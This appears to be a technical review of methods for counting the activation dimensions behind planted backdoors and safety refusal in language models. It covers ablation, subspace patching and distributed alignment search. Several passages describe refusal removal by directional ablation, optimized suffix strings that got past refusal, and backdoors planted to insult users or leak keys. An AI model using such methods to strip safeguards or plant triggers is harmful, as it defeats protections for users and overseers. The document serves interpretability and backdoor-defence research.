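The vector u is the part of b outside the refusal subspace. After this change, the matrix adds nothing along b, and its output within the refusal subspace is unchanged. When the planted behavior is a refusal, b lies mostly inside the refusal subspace, so removing the backdoor conflicts with protecting refusal.

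When Kim and colleagues removed the insult backdoor without this protection, the rate of harmful answers rose by 12.8 percentage points in Qwen, close to the 14-point rise in Gemma mentioned earlier. Protecting only the main refusal direction in Gemma reduced the rise to 11.6 points, and the full method reduced it to 5.8. Protecting one direction helped so little because most of the backdoor direction's overlap with the four-dimensional subspace lies outside the main refusal direction. In Gemma, the overlap averaged only 0.11 with the main refusal direction but was 0.40 with the whole subspace.

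The low leftover rates do not establish a necessity rank of one, since NEEDLE uses 23 directions, one per layer. It only stops each of those layers from adding to its own direction, so whatever earlier layers have written stays in the residual stream. The result does not seem to depend on LoRA, whose low-rank updates might have kept the backdoor simple. When Kim and colleagues planted the insult by training all the weights, NEEDLE still reduced its rate from 100% to 5.0% in Gemma and 2.0% in Qwen.

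A more serious limit is that all six backdoors produce a fixed text. Kim and colleagues identified the words that the backdoor directions make more likely. For the insult, these included "stupid" and "idiots", and for the code attack, "KEY" and "PRIVATE", along with fragments of the trigger. The directions may therefore mostly encode what the model is about to write, and a fixed text needs only one direction. A reply that varies with the prompt, such as agreeing with whatever capital city the user suggests, could need more.

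### The single refusal direction

In the best-known removal count, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that removing one direction was enough to suppress refusal. They computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts at many layers and token positions, then selected one of these vectors that caused refusals when added and had little effect on harmless prompts when ablated. When they ablated this same vector at every layer and token position, the models answered requests they would otherwise have refused.

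Wollschläger and colleagues repeated the test on seven open chat models. A separate model scored how far each response complied with a harmful request. The average success rate was below 10% for every unmodified model, and between 53% and 80% after ablation. One direction clearly carries much of refusal, but these results don't rule out a role for other directions.

### Refusal cones

To look for others, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for regions in which every direction controls refusal. They took N perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N and considered every combination λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N with no negative λ. These combinations form a cone. With N = 2, the cone is the quarter-plane between b₁ and b₂.

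To train the vectors, they applied the same three losses as before to the vectors and to random directions from inside the cone. They made the vectors perpendicular again after every step. To test a cone, they drew 256 random directions from it, ablated each one separately, and measured how often the model then complied with harmful requests.

They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, especially in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions.

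This is compatible with the single-direction result, though it seems to contradict it. A model might refuse only when two signals, stored along perpendicular directions, are both strong. Removing either signal would then stop the refusal, as would removing any direction in the cone between them. The necessity rank would be one even though the decision depends on two signals, so a removal count of one doesn't rule out a larger mediating subspace.

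A five-dimensional cone can also exist when refusal uses only one dimension, so finding one doesn't prove that refusal uses five. Suppose that refusal depends on a single signal along a direction v, and that this signal is zero for harmless requests. Ablating a direction at an angle θ to v leaves a share 1 − cos²θ of the signal. Five perpendicular directions at equal angles to v each have cos²θ = 1/5, so ablating any one of them leaves 80% of the signal. If refusal needs more than 80%, that is enough to stop it. These five directions are the edges of a cone, and every other direction in the cone is closer to v and removes more of the signal. Ablating any direction in the cone therefore stops refusal.

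Perpendicular directions can also affect each other. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction leave the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at each layer. They added a penalty to the loss to enforce this approximately over the first 90% of the layers.

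Several directions passed this stricter test. Each new direction was less effective than the last but still much more effective than a random vector. Removing more vectors does not by itself explain the advantage, described earlier, of ablating several of these directions together in Gemma 2 2B, because ablating several differences in means from different layers together brought no improvement. This is better evidence than the cones provide that refusal has more than one component, at least in that model.

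Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether input text, and not only ablation, can affect one of these directions. They appended strings of characters to harmful requests, optimizing the strings both to suppress the direction and to get an answer. The strings greatly weakened the direction and got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. This shows that text can weaken the direction, but not that weakening it caused the answers, because the optimization also directly rewarded answers.

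### Redundancy and restoration by later layers

A model can store the same signal in several directions, any of which is enough to produce the behavior. Removing one then has little or no effect, and the behavior stops only when all of them are gone. An experimenter who stops once further removals don't weaken the behavior will therefore stop too early. To check for this, the experimenter can remove the candidate directions both separately and together. If removing either of two directions alone has little or no effect but removing both stops the behavior, the two are redundant.

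Kim and colleagues made this kind of comparison for ordinary safety refusal in their backdoored models. They used 128 harmful requests that each model had refused and intervened at a single middle layer. The table shows how often the model still refused. The control columns give the range over three random changes of the same size as the real one.

| Directions removed | Gemma | Gemma, random control | Qwen | Qwen, random control |
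|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | – | 96% | – |
| Main refusal direction | 48% | 73–92% | 70% | 83–87% |
| Three further directions only | 27% | 64–74% | 59% | 74–84% |
| All four | 18% | 56–81% | 44% | 73–81% |

Removing the three further directions while leaving the main one in place stopped more refusals than removing only the main one. So at this one layer, the difference in means is neither the only direction that carries refusal nor the most important part of the subspace. Removing all four directions still left many refusals.

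One possible reason is that later layers restore what the experimenter removed. If the ablation covers only layer 10, attention in layer 11 may copy the same signal from another token position, where it remains. The experimenter can check for this by measuring rᵀh in the layers after the ablation. If the component has returned, later layers may be adding only what they always add, or they may be adding more because the component is missing, which is called self-repair. The experimenter can tell which by comparing what each later layer adds along r with and without the ablation.

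Ablating the direction at every layer and position, as in the 2024 refusal experiments, prevents it from returning. If the direction changes from layer to layer, each layer's estimate should also account for earlier removals. Belrose and colleagues do this by fitting LEACE at the first layer, passing the altered activations to the second layer, fitting it again there, and so on. They warn that fitting every layer on the unaltered model may fail to erase the concept fully.

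Later layers can also make the count too low. If removing one direction also weakens a perpendicular direction in a later layer, one removal reduces the effect of both directions but is counted only once.

### Telling removal from damage

Nearly any large enough change to a model's activations will disrupt some behavior, so the experiment needs a control, such as removing a random subspace of the same rank. Belrose and colleagues used this control when they erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, removing random subspaces left the prediction error at 0.69 bits per byte of text, while erasing the part-of-speech subspace with LEACE raised it to 1.73.

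The random-subspace control rules out that removing any k directions would have the same effect, but it is easy to pass. A random k-dimensional subspace contains, on average, only k/d of an activation's squared length, where d is the activation's number of dimensions. For four directions out of 4,096, that is about 0.1%. Estimated directions usually contain far more, so ablating them changes the activation much more.

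Kim and colleagues' refusal test uses a stricter control, random changes that match the size of the real change. When matched to the removal of all four directions, the random changes lowered refusals in Gemma from 95% to an average of 70%. The real removal lowered refusals by 77 points, so about 25 of those points could come from a large disturbance in any direction. A control that matched only the rank would probably not have shown this effect.

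Kim and colleagues did not run the same control for the backdoor directions, but another of their tests partly makes up for this. When they estimated the directions at the last token of the prompt instead of over the whole response, removing 23 of them left the insult rate in Gemma at 100%. Removing an arbitrary set of 23 directions is therefore not enough to stop the behavior.

Damage depends on how the experimenter removes directions as well as how many. Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with an older method that does not correct for correlations between coordinates. Both erased the same linear information about parts of speech, but LLaMA 7B's prediction error rose to 3.24 with the older method and to 1.73 with LEACE. If they had used only the older method, they would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. Ordinary directional ablation does not correct for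 these correlations either, so it could also exaggerate how much a behavior depends on a direction.

The experimenter should also apply the same removal to clean prompts and test abilities close to the planted behavior. The 0% for the code attack would mean little if the edited models could no longer write code. Kim and colleagues checked this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The two Gemma models with the code attack solved 61% and 59% before the edit, and 62% and 59% after it.

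## Counting by copying a subspace from one run to another

Removing directions can show that a behavior depends on them, but not that they are enough to produce it. To test that, an experimenter can copy part of the activation from a triggered run into a clean run and check whether the planted behavior appears.

### Sufficiency, necessity and the complement

With δ = h′ − h as the trigger difference and P as the basis of a k-dimensional subspace, subspace patching changes the clean run to

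h ← h + PPᵀδ

If the planted reply appears, the k directions are sufficient at that site. The reverse experiment starts from the triggered run and restores the clean component:

h′ ← h′ − PPᵀδ

If the reply disappears, the directions are necessary. Unlike directional ablation, this patch sets the component along those directions to its value on the same prompt without the trigger.

The experimenter should also copy the complement, meaning everything outside the subspace: h ← h + (I − PPᵀ)δ. In the toy example with a cutoff of 0.4, copying only the diagonal starts the reply on every prompt, but so does copying everything except the diagonal. The diagonal is therefore sufficient but not necessary, so the first result alone doesn't show that only one direction carries the behavior.

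Copying the complement into the clean run gives the same activation as restoring the clean component in the triggered run, because h + (I − PPᵀ)δ = h′ − PPᵀδ. If the site covers every token position of one layer and the two prompts have the same length, the later layers receive identical inputs, so the two experiments are the same. At a smaller site, the experiments can differ because the other positions hold clean activations in one run and triggered activations in the other.

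### Reading a count from a curve

To get a count, the experimenter patches subspaces of increasing dimension k, such as those spanned by the top k singular vectors of the difference matrix, and plots the effect against k. The effect is zero at k = 0 and equals that of whole-state patching at k = d. The count is the smallest k that reaches a chosen share of the whole-state effect, such as 95%.

Whole-state patching is a good reference because it doesn't require choosing directions. It transfers exactly what the trigger changed at the site. If it has no effect, the trigger does not act through that site alone, and a count of directions there has little meaning.

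The count also depends on how the effect is measured. One measure is how often the planted reply appears. Another is the change in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the planted reply's first token to that of the usual reply's first token. Suppose whole-state patching raises the log odds by 10, but a rise of 6 is enough to produce the planted reply. A subspace that recovers 60% of the change in log odds then produces the reply every time. So does a subspace that raises the log odds by 20, so the reply rate can't be used to detect a patch that has a larger effect than the trigger.

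### A pathway that the model normally leaves idle

A patch can have a larger effect than the trigger because it can put the model into a state that no prompt produces. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a direction that is the sum of two perpendicular parts. The input changes the activation along the first part, which they call disconnected because it doesn't affect later layers. The second part, which they call dormant, would affect later layers, but the input never changes the activation along it. Patching along either part alone has no effect. Patching along their sum takes the change along the disconnected part and adds half of it along the dormant part, which affects the output.

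Their smallest example is a linear network with three hidden units. It turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. If the clean input is 1 and the other input is 5, the hidden activations differ by δ = (4, 0, 4). Copying the third unit into the clean run gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

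Copying along (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5. The component of δ in that direction is 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. But without patching, the second unit is zero for every input to this network.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They studied an ability that comes from ordinary pretraining, rather than a backdoor or refusal. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary", the name that occurs only once. To do this, it relies on a representation of whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers copied activations from a run on the same prompt with the first two names swapped. These activations encode the wrong position, so they should make the model predict "John".

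They used gradient descent to find one direction for this in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer, both at the last token. The table shows how much of the gap between the two names' scores each patch removed. At 100%, the model on average no longer prefers either name. The last column shows how often each patch switched the model's answer to the wrong name.

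| Copied part | Gap removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that later layers read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the relevant attention heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation cannot affect later layers. Copying the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer, but copying one direction within it removed almost half of the gap. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers kept only the part of the direction that can affect later layers, as we would expect if the direction relied on a disconnected part.

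The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test, and Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful to the model's own computation. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because every earlier component that affects the last token has to write to it.

Using 100-dimensional subspaces in the MLP did not solve the problem, and the effect was slightly stronger. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so such directions can exist where training has stored nothing.

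### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these effects illusions. Their technical argument is that the test that keeps only the part of a direction that affects later layers would also reject the third unit of the linear network, even though that unit carries the signal. The output depends only on the activation's component along (0, 2, 1), so the part of (0, 0, 1) that affects it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the original effect remains.

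This figure is low because the vector is too short. A subspace patch needs a vector of length one, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length restores the output of 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to weaken the effect further, but here it strengthens it. The rescaled test is still no more useful in this example, because the output depends on only one direction. The dormant-pathway direction therefore has the same rescaled part, (0, 2, 1)/√5, and also passes.

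Their broader point does not depend on this example. The directions in which inputs move an activation are generally not perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore. Even a direction that the model uses can therefore have a disconnected part, so finding one is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction.

Wu and colleagues also question how much the MLP direction affects the model's answers. GPT-2 Small solves the task 91.6% of the time, and copying the direction switches 4.2% of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The gap between the names' scores can shrink a lot without changing the answer. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap in log odds halves, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues defend measuring the gap by pointing out that several components often contribute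 to one signal, so three components that each removed half of the gap would together reliably switch the answer.

In a larger GPT-2 model, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate MLP direction for each pair of facts. Patching it could, for example, make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues also object that a direction trained and tested on the same pair only has to force one particular answer, which many directions could probably do. This objection matters for backdoors with a fixed reply, because a direction that makes the model write "You are stupid!" on any prompt would pass the sufficiency test even if the trigger works in another way.

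The two groups agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and switched about 4% of answers with an MLP direction and about 70% with a residual-stream direction. They disagree about what the MLP result means. The MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the name's position and normally cancel out, in which case the patch changes only one. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely, partly because of the result with random weights, but they concede that nobody has a clear definition of the true mechanism. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure.

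### Why a part can exceed the whole

Copying the residual-stream direction removed 140.7% of the gap, more than the 123.6% removed by copying the entire residual stream, even though the entire stream includes everything the direction could transfer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains such results with a linear approximation.

Let z be the log odds of the triggered reply over the usual one, and let w be the gradient of z with respect to the activation at the site. Adding a small vector u to the activation changes z by about wᵀu. The effects of copying the subspace, its complement and the whole activation are then

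- subspace: wᵀPPᵀδ
- complement: wᵀ(I − PPᵀ)δ
- whole: wᵀδ

The first two add up to the third, because PPᵀ + (I − PPᵀ) = I. The subspace therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the complement has a negative effect. This holds for any subspace, and also for averages over prompts.

The result is exact in the three-unit network because the network is linear. Copying the third unit changes the output by +4, copying along (1, 1, 0)/√2 also changes it by +4, and copying along the remaining perpendicular direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, changes it by −4. These changes add up to +4, the whole effect. Copying the first two directions together raises the output from 1 to 9, a change of +8, which is twice the whole effect.

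In GPT-2 Small, the approximation implies that the rest of the residual stream increases the gap by about 17 percentage points (140.7 minus 123.6). For the MLP direction, the rest would have to increase it by about 55 points. So even for the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, part of the effect comes from not copying the rest of the residual stream.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example. The input moves the activation by δ = (1, 0), and the gradient is w = (1, 1), at 45° to δ. The whole effect is wᵀδ = 1. For a single direction d of length one, the effect is

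(wᵀd)(dᵀδ)

Copying along d = (1, 0) changes z by 1, the same as adding all of δ. But copying along the direction halfway between δ and w, at 22.5° to each, adds (0.8536, 0.3536) and changes z by 1.207. The rest of δ, (0.1464, −0.3536), changes z by −0.207. Changing the input never changes the second coordinate, but this copy raises it by 0.3536, and adding the rest of δ would lower it by the same amount.

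The direction halfway between is always the best one for a single prompt. If θ is the angle between δ and w, and d lies between them at an angle φ to δ, then

effect of d = |w||δ| cos φ cos(θ − φ) = ½|w||δ| [cos θ + cos(2φ − θ)]

This is largest when φ = θ/2. The whole effect is |w||δ| cos θ, so for angles below 90° the best direction exceeds it by a factor of

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

At 45° the factor is 1.207, and it grows without limit as θ approaches 90°. At 90°, for example with w = (0, 1), the whole effect is zero, but the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. This is the dormant pathway again, since the input moves only the first coordinate and the output depends only on the second.

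Large angles are common in real models. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured pretrained models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters on ordinary tasks such as grammar, sentiment and factual recall (not backdoors or refusal). For tasks with two possible answers, the median angle at the last layer's output was 79.7°, which gives a factor of 3.3 in the formula. In the 13 models to which the formula applies, its predictions were typically within 2% to 6% of the largest effect that a search found. The approximation is less reliable in earlier layers, partly because a patch there can change how strongly later positions attend to the site.

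### What reaching 100% means for a count

A curve of effect against rank can rise above 100% and come back down because the complement can have a negative effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz find the highest possible curve by averaging the matrix ½(wδᵀ + δwᵀ) over prompts. Under the linear approximation, the best k-dimensional subspace has an average effect equal to the sum of the averaged matrix's k largest eigenvalues, and all the eigenvalues add up to the whole effect. Unlike the squared singular values in a spectrum of activation differences, these eigenvalues can be negative. In the two-dimensional example they are 1.207 and −0.207, so the curve rises from 0 to 121% and then falls to 100%. For the three-unit network, the curve's values are 0, 208%, 208% and 100%.

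The plateau at 208% is an example of a more general problem. If the gradient points the same way on every prompt, the matrix has only one positive eigenvalue, no matter how many directions the trigger moves. One well-chosen direction then recovers at least 100% of the effect, and adding more directions cannot increase the maximum. The experimenter will count one dimension, mainly because z compares only two replies. For a similar reason, removing a single direction is enough to defeat any linear classifier of a two-valued label. The gradient may point in nearly the same direction on every prompt for a backdoor with a fixed reply, although the usual replies it replaces differ between prompts.

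A low-rank patch that fails can be more informative. Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested completing a sentence with the right name, using twenty different names. At the last layer's output, the best single direction they found recovered less than the whole effect in every model, while the subspaces they trained recovered more than the whole effect in every case from rank 16 onward. But telling twenty names apart can take up to nineteen directions, so even at those ranks an average above 100% does not show that the subspace contains everything the model uses.

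Copying the complement reveals an excess, but it does not always distinguish a dormant pathway from the one the model uses. In the three-unit network, copying along (1, 1, 0)/√2 recovers 100% of the effect. Copying everything else turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, −2, 5), but the output stays at 1 because the complement contains the third unit's effect of +4 and another effect of −4 that cancels it. This direction therefore does as well as the third unit on both tests.

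One precaution is to choose directions only from the span of the trigger differences. In the three-unit network, every difference lies along (1, 0, 1), so only one direction is available, and patching along it is the same as whole-state patching. The same is true of patching along the difference in means whenever the trigger moves the activation along the same line on every prompt. When the differences vary more, the restriction limits the excess but doesn't always remove it. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that for an activation with 2,048 dimensions and an angle of 85°, the best unrestricted direction has 6.24 times the whole-state effect. Restricting the choice to eight dimensions (the mean shift and seven random directions) reduces this to about 1.10 times.

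Even with this restriction, one must still choose among the remaining directions. Adding them in order of movement can make the count too high, as it can with ablation, while choosing them for their effect can make it lower than the number the trigger uses. The sufficiency rank is defined as the minimum over all subspaces, including those that use a dormant pathway, so a rank of one means that some single direction can start the behavior, but the trigger may start it differently.

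## Learning the subspace with distributed alignment search

Patching the top singular directions or the difference in means tests only subspaces that the experimenter picked in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead uses gradient descent to look for the k-dimensional subspace whose patching best produces the expected output. Since DAS isn't limited to a few candidates, a failure at low k is stronger evidence that the behavior needs more than k dimensions. However, training may find a subspace that produces the output in a way the trigger never does, so a success can be weaker evidence that the trigger acts through that subspace.

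### Pairs, rotation and swap

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS to test whether a network carries out a simple algorithm with known variables. The simplest algorithm for a backdoor has one variable, a bit that is 1 when the trigger is present. The algorithm gives the planted reply if the bit is 1 and an ordinary answer if it is 0.

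The experimenter draws prompts in pairs, a base and a source. The model processes the base prompt, but at the chosen site the experimenter replaces part of its activation with the same part from the source run. If that part carries the bit and nothing else, the model should answer the base prompt as if it had the source's trigger status:

| Base prompt | Source prompt | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
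| Clean | Triggered | Planted reply |
| Triggered | Clean | Ordinary answer to the base prompt |
| Clean | Clean | Ordinary answer to the base prompt |
| Triggered | Triggered | Planted reply |

Using different prompts for the base and the source helps rule out subspaces that are too large. If the two differ only in the trigger, copying the entire activation gives the expected output in all four cases wherever whole-state patching works, so training does not penalize an oversized subspace. With different prompts, copying too much also carries over the source's topic, and the model may answer the wrong question.

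To choose the part to copy, DAS learns a rotation, an orthogonal d × d matrix R that expresses the activation in new perpendicular coordinates. Each swap has three steps:

1. Compute the rotated activations Rh_base and Rh_source.
2. Replace the first k coordinates of Rh_base with those of Rh_source.
3. Multiply the result by Rᵀ to return to the original coordinates, and let the model finish its computation.

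If the first k rows of R form the columns of P, the swap is subspace patching with a learned P. Training leaves the model's own weights alone and adjusts only R, usually to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ log p(expected output, after the swap)

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the patched model gives the expected output. If the four cases in the table are equally common, a swap that does nothing scores 50%, because the base run already gives the expected output in the last two cases.

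Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters using a network with two hidden units that should output "true" only if both inputs are 1. The network rotates the input (x₁, x₂) by 20° to get (h₁, h₂), and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying the first input from the source should change the output to "true". The hidden activations are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Copying the first hidden unit gives (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is only 1.54, so the output stays "false". Rotating the activations back by 20° first recovers x₁ and x₂, and copying the first coordinate then gives the right output. An experimenter who swapped only individual units would wrongly conclude that the network does not keep the two inputs apart.

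A subspace can get a perfect score and still hold more than one bit. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word. They used DAS to look for one bit, whether the word in the first sentence implies the word in the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". DAS found a subspace with 100% accuracy, but it contained separate representations of the two words, not a representation of the relation between them. Similarly, a subspace that passes the test for "the trigger is present" might store the words of the trigger, from which later layers compute the bit. It would then have more dimensions than one bit requires.

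### Choosing the number of coordinates

Experimenters must choose k, the number of dimensions in the subspace, before training DAS. To count dimensions, they train a separate rotation for each of several values of k, score each on new pairs, and take the smallest k that reaches a stated score. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) points out that a full sweep over a 1,024-dimensional activation would take 1,024 training runs. In practice, experimenters try only a few values, so the smallest k that reaches the score may be one they skipped.

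Wu and colleagues therefore proposed Boundless DAS, which learns k together with the rotation. Instead of either swapping a coordinate or leaving it alone, it mixes the two runs. For a single variable, the weight of the source in rotated coordinate i is approximately

Mᵢ = sigmoid((b − i)/β)

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, b is a trainable boundary, and β is a temperature that controls how sharp the boundary is. The rotated activation becomes

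(1 − M) ∘ Rh_base + M ∘ Rh_source

where ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. With b = 8 and β = 2, the source has a weight of 0.88 in coordinate 4, 0.5 in coordinate 8 and 0.12 in coordinate 12. Because the weights change smoothly with b, gradient descent can move the boundary. The experimenter lowers β during training until nearly every weight is close to 0 or 1, and rounds the weights at the end. The number of coordinates with weight 1 is the learned k.

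This k may not be the smallest one that works, because the published loss is cross-entropy alone. With no penalty for a wide subspace, the boundary moves down only if copying too many coordinates makes the output worse. A sweep over k takes longer but comes closer to measuring the sufficiency rank.

Wu and colleagues tested Boundless DAS on Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. The model had to say whether a price lay between two bounds, which it did correctly 85% of the time. They compared four hypotheses about how it does this. The first used one bit for whether the price exceeds the lower bound, and the second used a bit for each bound. Both reached an accuracy of 85% or more at some sites. The other two used the midpoint of the interval or the interval as a whole, and reached at most about 72%. Random rotations scored about 50% for the first two hypotheses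 and 60% for the others. Boundless DAS can therefore fail to find a subspace that supports a wrong hypothesis, at least when the hypotheses predict different outputs.

### A dimension sweep on truthfulness

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that DAS was the best of the methods they compared for locating a given variable in a model's activations. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the activations.

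*The Confidence Manifold* gives a more specific argument for using DAS to measure rank. The paper studies the correctness of answers rather than a planted behavior, but its argument also applies to backdoors. The paper compares three kinds of experiment.

In the steering test, adding multiples of a learned direction to the activations of Qwen2-7B changed its error rate from 61% at one end of the range to 52% at the other, while random and perpendicular directions changed it by less than one percentage point. This shows that the direction influences the answers, but other directions might too. In the erasure test, removing one direction reduced the detection of correct answers to chance in all five models tested, so the information in that direction is necessary for linear detection. But for any two-valued label, removing one direction is enough to do this, whatever the rank of the mechanism.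 Only DAS tests subspaces of different dimensions against the same causal criterion, so *The Confidence Manifold* treats it as the only one of the three methods that bounds the rank.

The sweep used answers to questions about common misconceptions. For each dimension, the table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one (guessing gives 0.5).

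| Model | k = 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.742 | 0.741 | 0.762 | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.784 | 0.783 | 0.763 | 0.779 | 0.739 | 0.754 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.925 | 0.927 | 0.919 | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.894 |

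The scores peak at one to five dimensions, and *The Confidence Manifold* reports that four of the five models do worse at 32 dimensions. It concludes that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect.

The results are about equally consistent with one dimension, which scores within 0.011 of the peak in every model. Differences this small do not identify a peak, because the standard deviation between test folds was typically 0.01 to 0.03 in a similar sweep with a different method. The decline at 32 dimensions is not evidence of low rank either, because a 32-dimensional subspace can contain the best five-dimensional one plus 27 directions that have no effect. If it scores worse, training probably fitted noise in a limited set of examples.

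There is also a problem with what the swaps had to achieve. The experiment used stored activations, and a swap succeeded if it flipped the prediction of a classifier attached to them. The language model never continued from the swapped activation. If the classifier is linear, with weight vector w, then copying the component along w gives the base exactly the source's score:

wᵀ[h + w wᵀ(h′ − h)/|w|²] = wᵀh′

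One direction would then always be enough, as it is for erasure. The sweep can show the fewest dimensions a detector needs, but not how many the model uses when it answers. For a backdoor, the swap would have to happen while the model runs, and the score would have to depend on the model's output.

### What the training objective adds

Tanyel and Ayvaz ran DAS this way on 90 ordinary language tasks in fourteen pretrained models. They began at the last layer's output for the last token. The model's next-token prediction depends only on this vector, so patching the whole state there has the same effect as replacing the entire prompt. They trained single directions with several objectives, starting from the same three random directions each time, and measured how far each trained direction moved the log odds of the two answers.

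When trained with cross-entropy, the usual objective, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of whole-state patching, depending on the model. As before, a larger effect than whole-state patching implies, to first order, that the direction's complement has a negative effect.

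Training with cross-entropy favors directions that have a larger effect than whole-state patching, because the loss reaches zero only when the patched model gives the expected answer a probability of 1, and the probability is rarely that high when the model processes the source prompt itself. Training therefore continues to increase the effect after it has matched that of whole-state patching. The exceptions fit this explanation. In 27 of the 28 combinations where some direction clearly exceeded whole-state patching but training with cross-entropy did not find one, the base answer was a word such as "ever", to which the models gave a probability well under 1%. Lowering a probability that is already near zero hardly reduces the cross-entropy, although it can change the log odds a lot.

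Replacing the objective removed most of the excess. When Tanyel and Ayvaz minimized the squared difference between the effects of the swap and of whole-state patching on each pair, the swap's effect was typically within 3.0% of the whole-state effect. Matching the model's full next-token distribution on the source prompt gave a median of 0.91 to 1.06 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model. The site, training pairs and starting directions were the same, so the difference must come from the objective. Training for ten passes through the data instead of one made little difference.

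Interchange intervention accuracy often does not show the excess, because it records only which answer is more likely. In 317 of the 1,103 combinations where DAS exceeded whole-state patching, both methods produced the expected answer on every pair. In another 555, DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching. This higher accuracy is not a success, because at the last layer's output the accuracy of whole-state patching is the model's own accuracy on the source prompts. Patching a subspace that scores higher there must produce the expected answer on some pairs where the source prompt itself does not.

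The problem is more serious in earlier layers, where the site may not matter for the behavior at all. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy DAS with whole-state patching in six models with up to about 1 billion parameters. They tested 18,221 sites, each a single token position at one layer, and DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another position. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole prompt.

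In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B read positive and negative versions of a short film review, which differed in an adjective and a verb. Copying the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 from one version to the other produced only 9% of the effect of switching reviews, while copying one learned direction there produced 86%. When the researchers kept all later attention patterns as they were in the unpatched run, the effect of the learned direction fell to 9%. The direction had worked mostly by making later positions attend more to the verb, which changing the verb in the text did not do.

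A DAS sweep on a backdoor could likewise yield a sufficiency rank of one at a site through which the trigger hardly acts. Patching the whole state at that site would reveal this. The whole-state effect is also a better training target. In the earlier layers, training toward a site's whole-state effect roughly reproduced that effect, whereas training toward the effect of replacing the whole prompt again produced a larger one.

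### Why a flat curve cannot count dimensions

A better objective removes the excess but does not determine how many dimensions carry the behavior. As the eigenvalues showed, if the gradient of the log odds points the same way on every pair, a single direction can have the largest possible effect under the linear approximation. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that this maximum is the same for every subspace dimension k below d.

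A curve of effect against k can therefore be flat from k = 1 even if the trigger moves activations in many directions. Suppose a backdoored model receives ten kinds of prompt, and the trigger raises a different coordinate by 1 for each kind. The log odds of the planted reply are the sum of the ten coordinates. Copying along (1, …, 1)/√10 raises every coordinate by 0.1, so the sum rises by 1, which is the trigger's full effect. This works on every prompt, so the curve stays at 100% from k = 1 onward. A trigger that always raises the same coordinate would produce the same curve, but its spectrum of trigger differences would have one nonzero value instead of ten equal ones.

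Training toward the whole-state effect does not help here, because one direction already matches that effect exactly on every pair.

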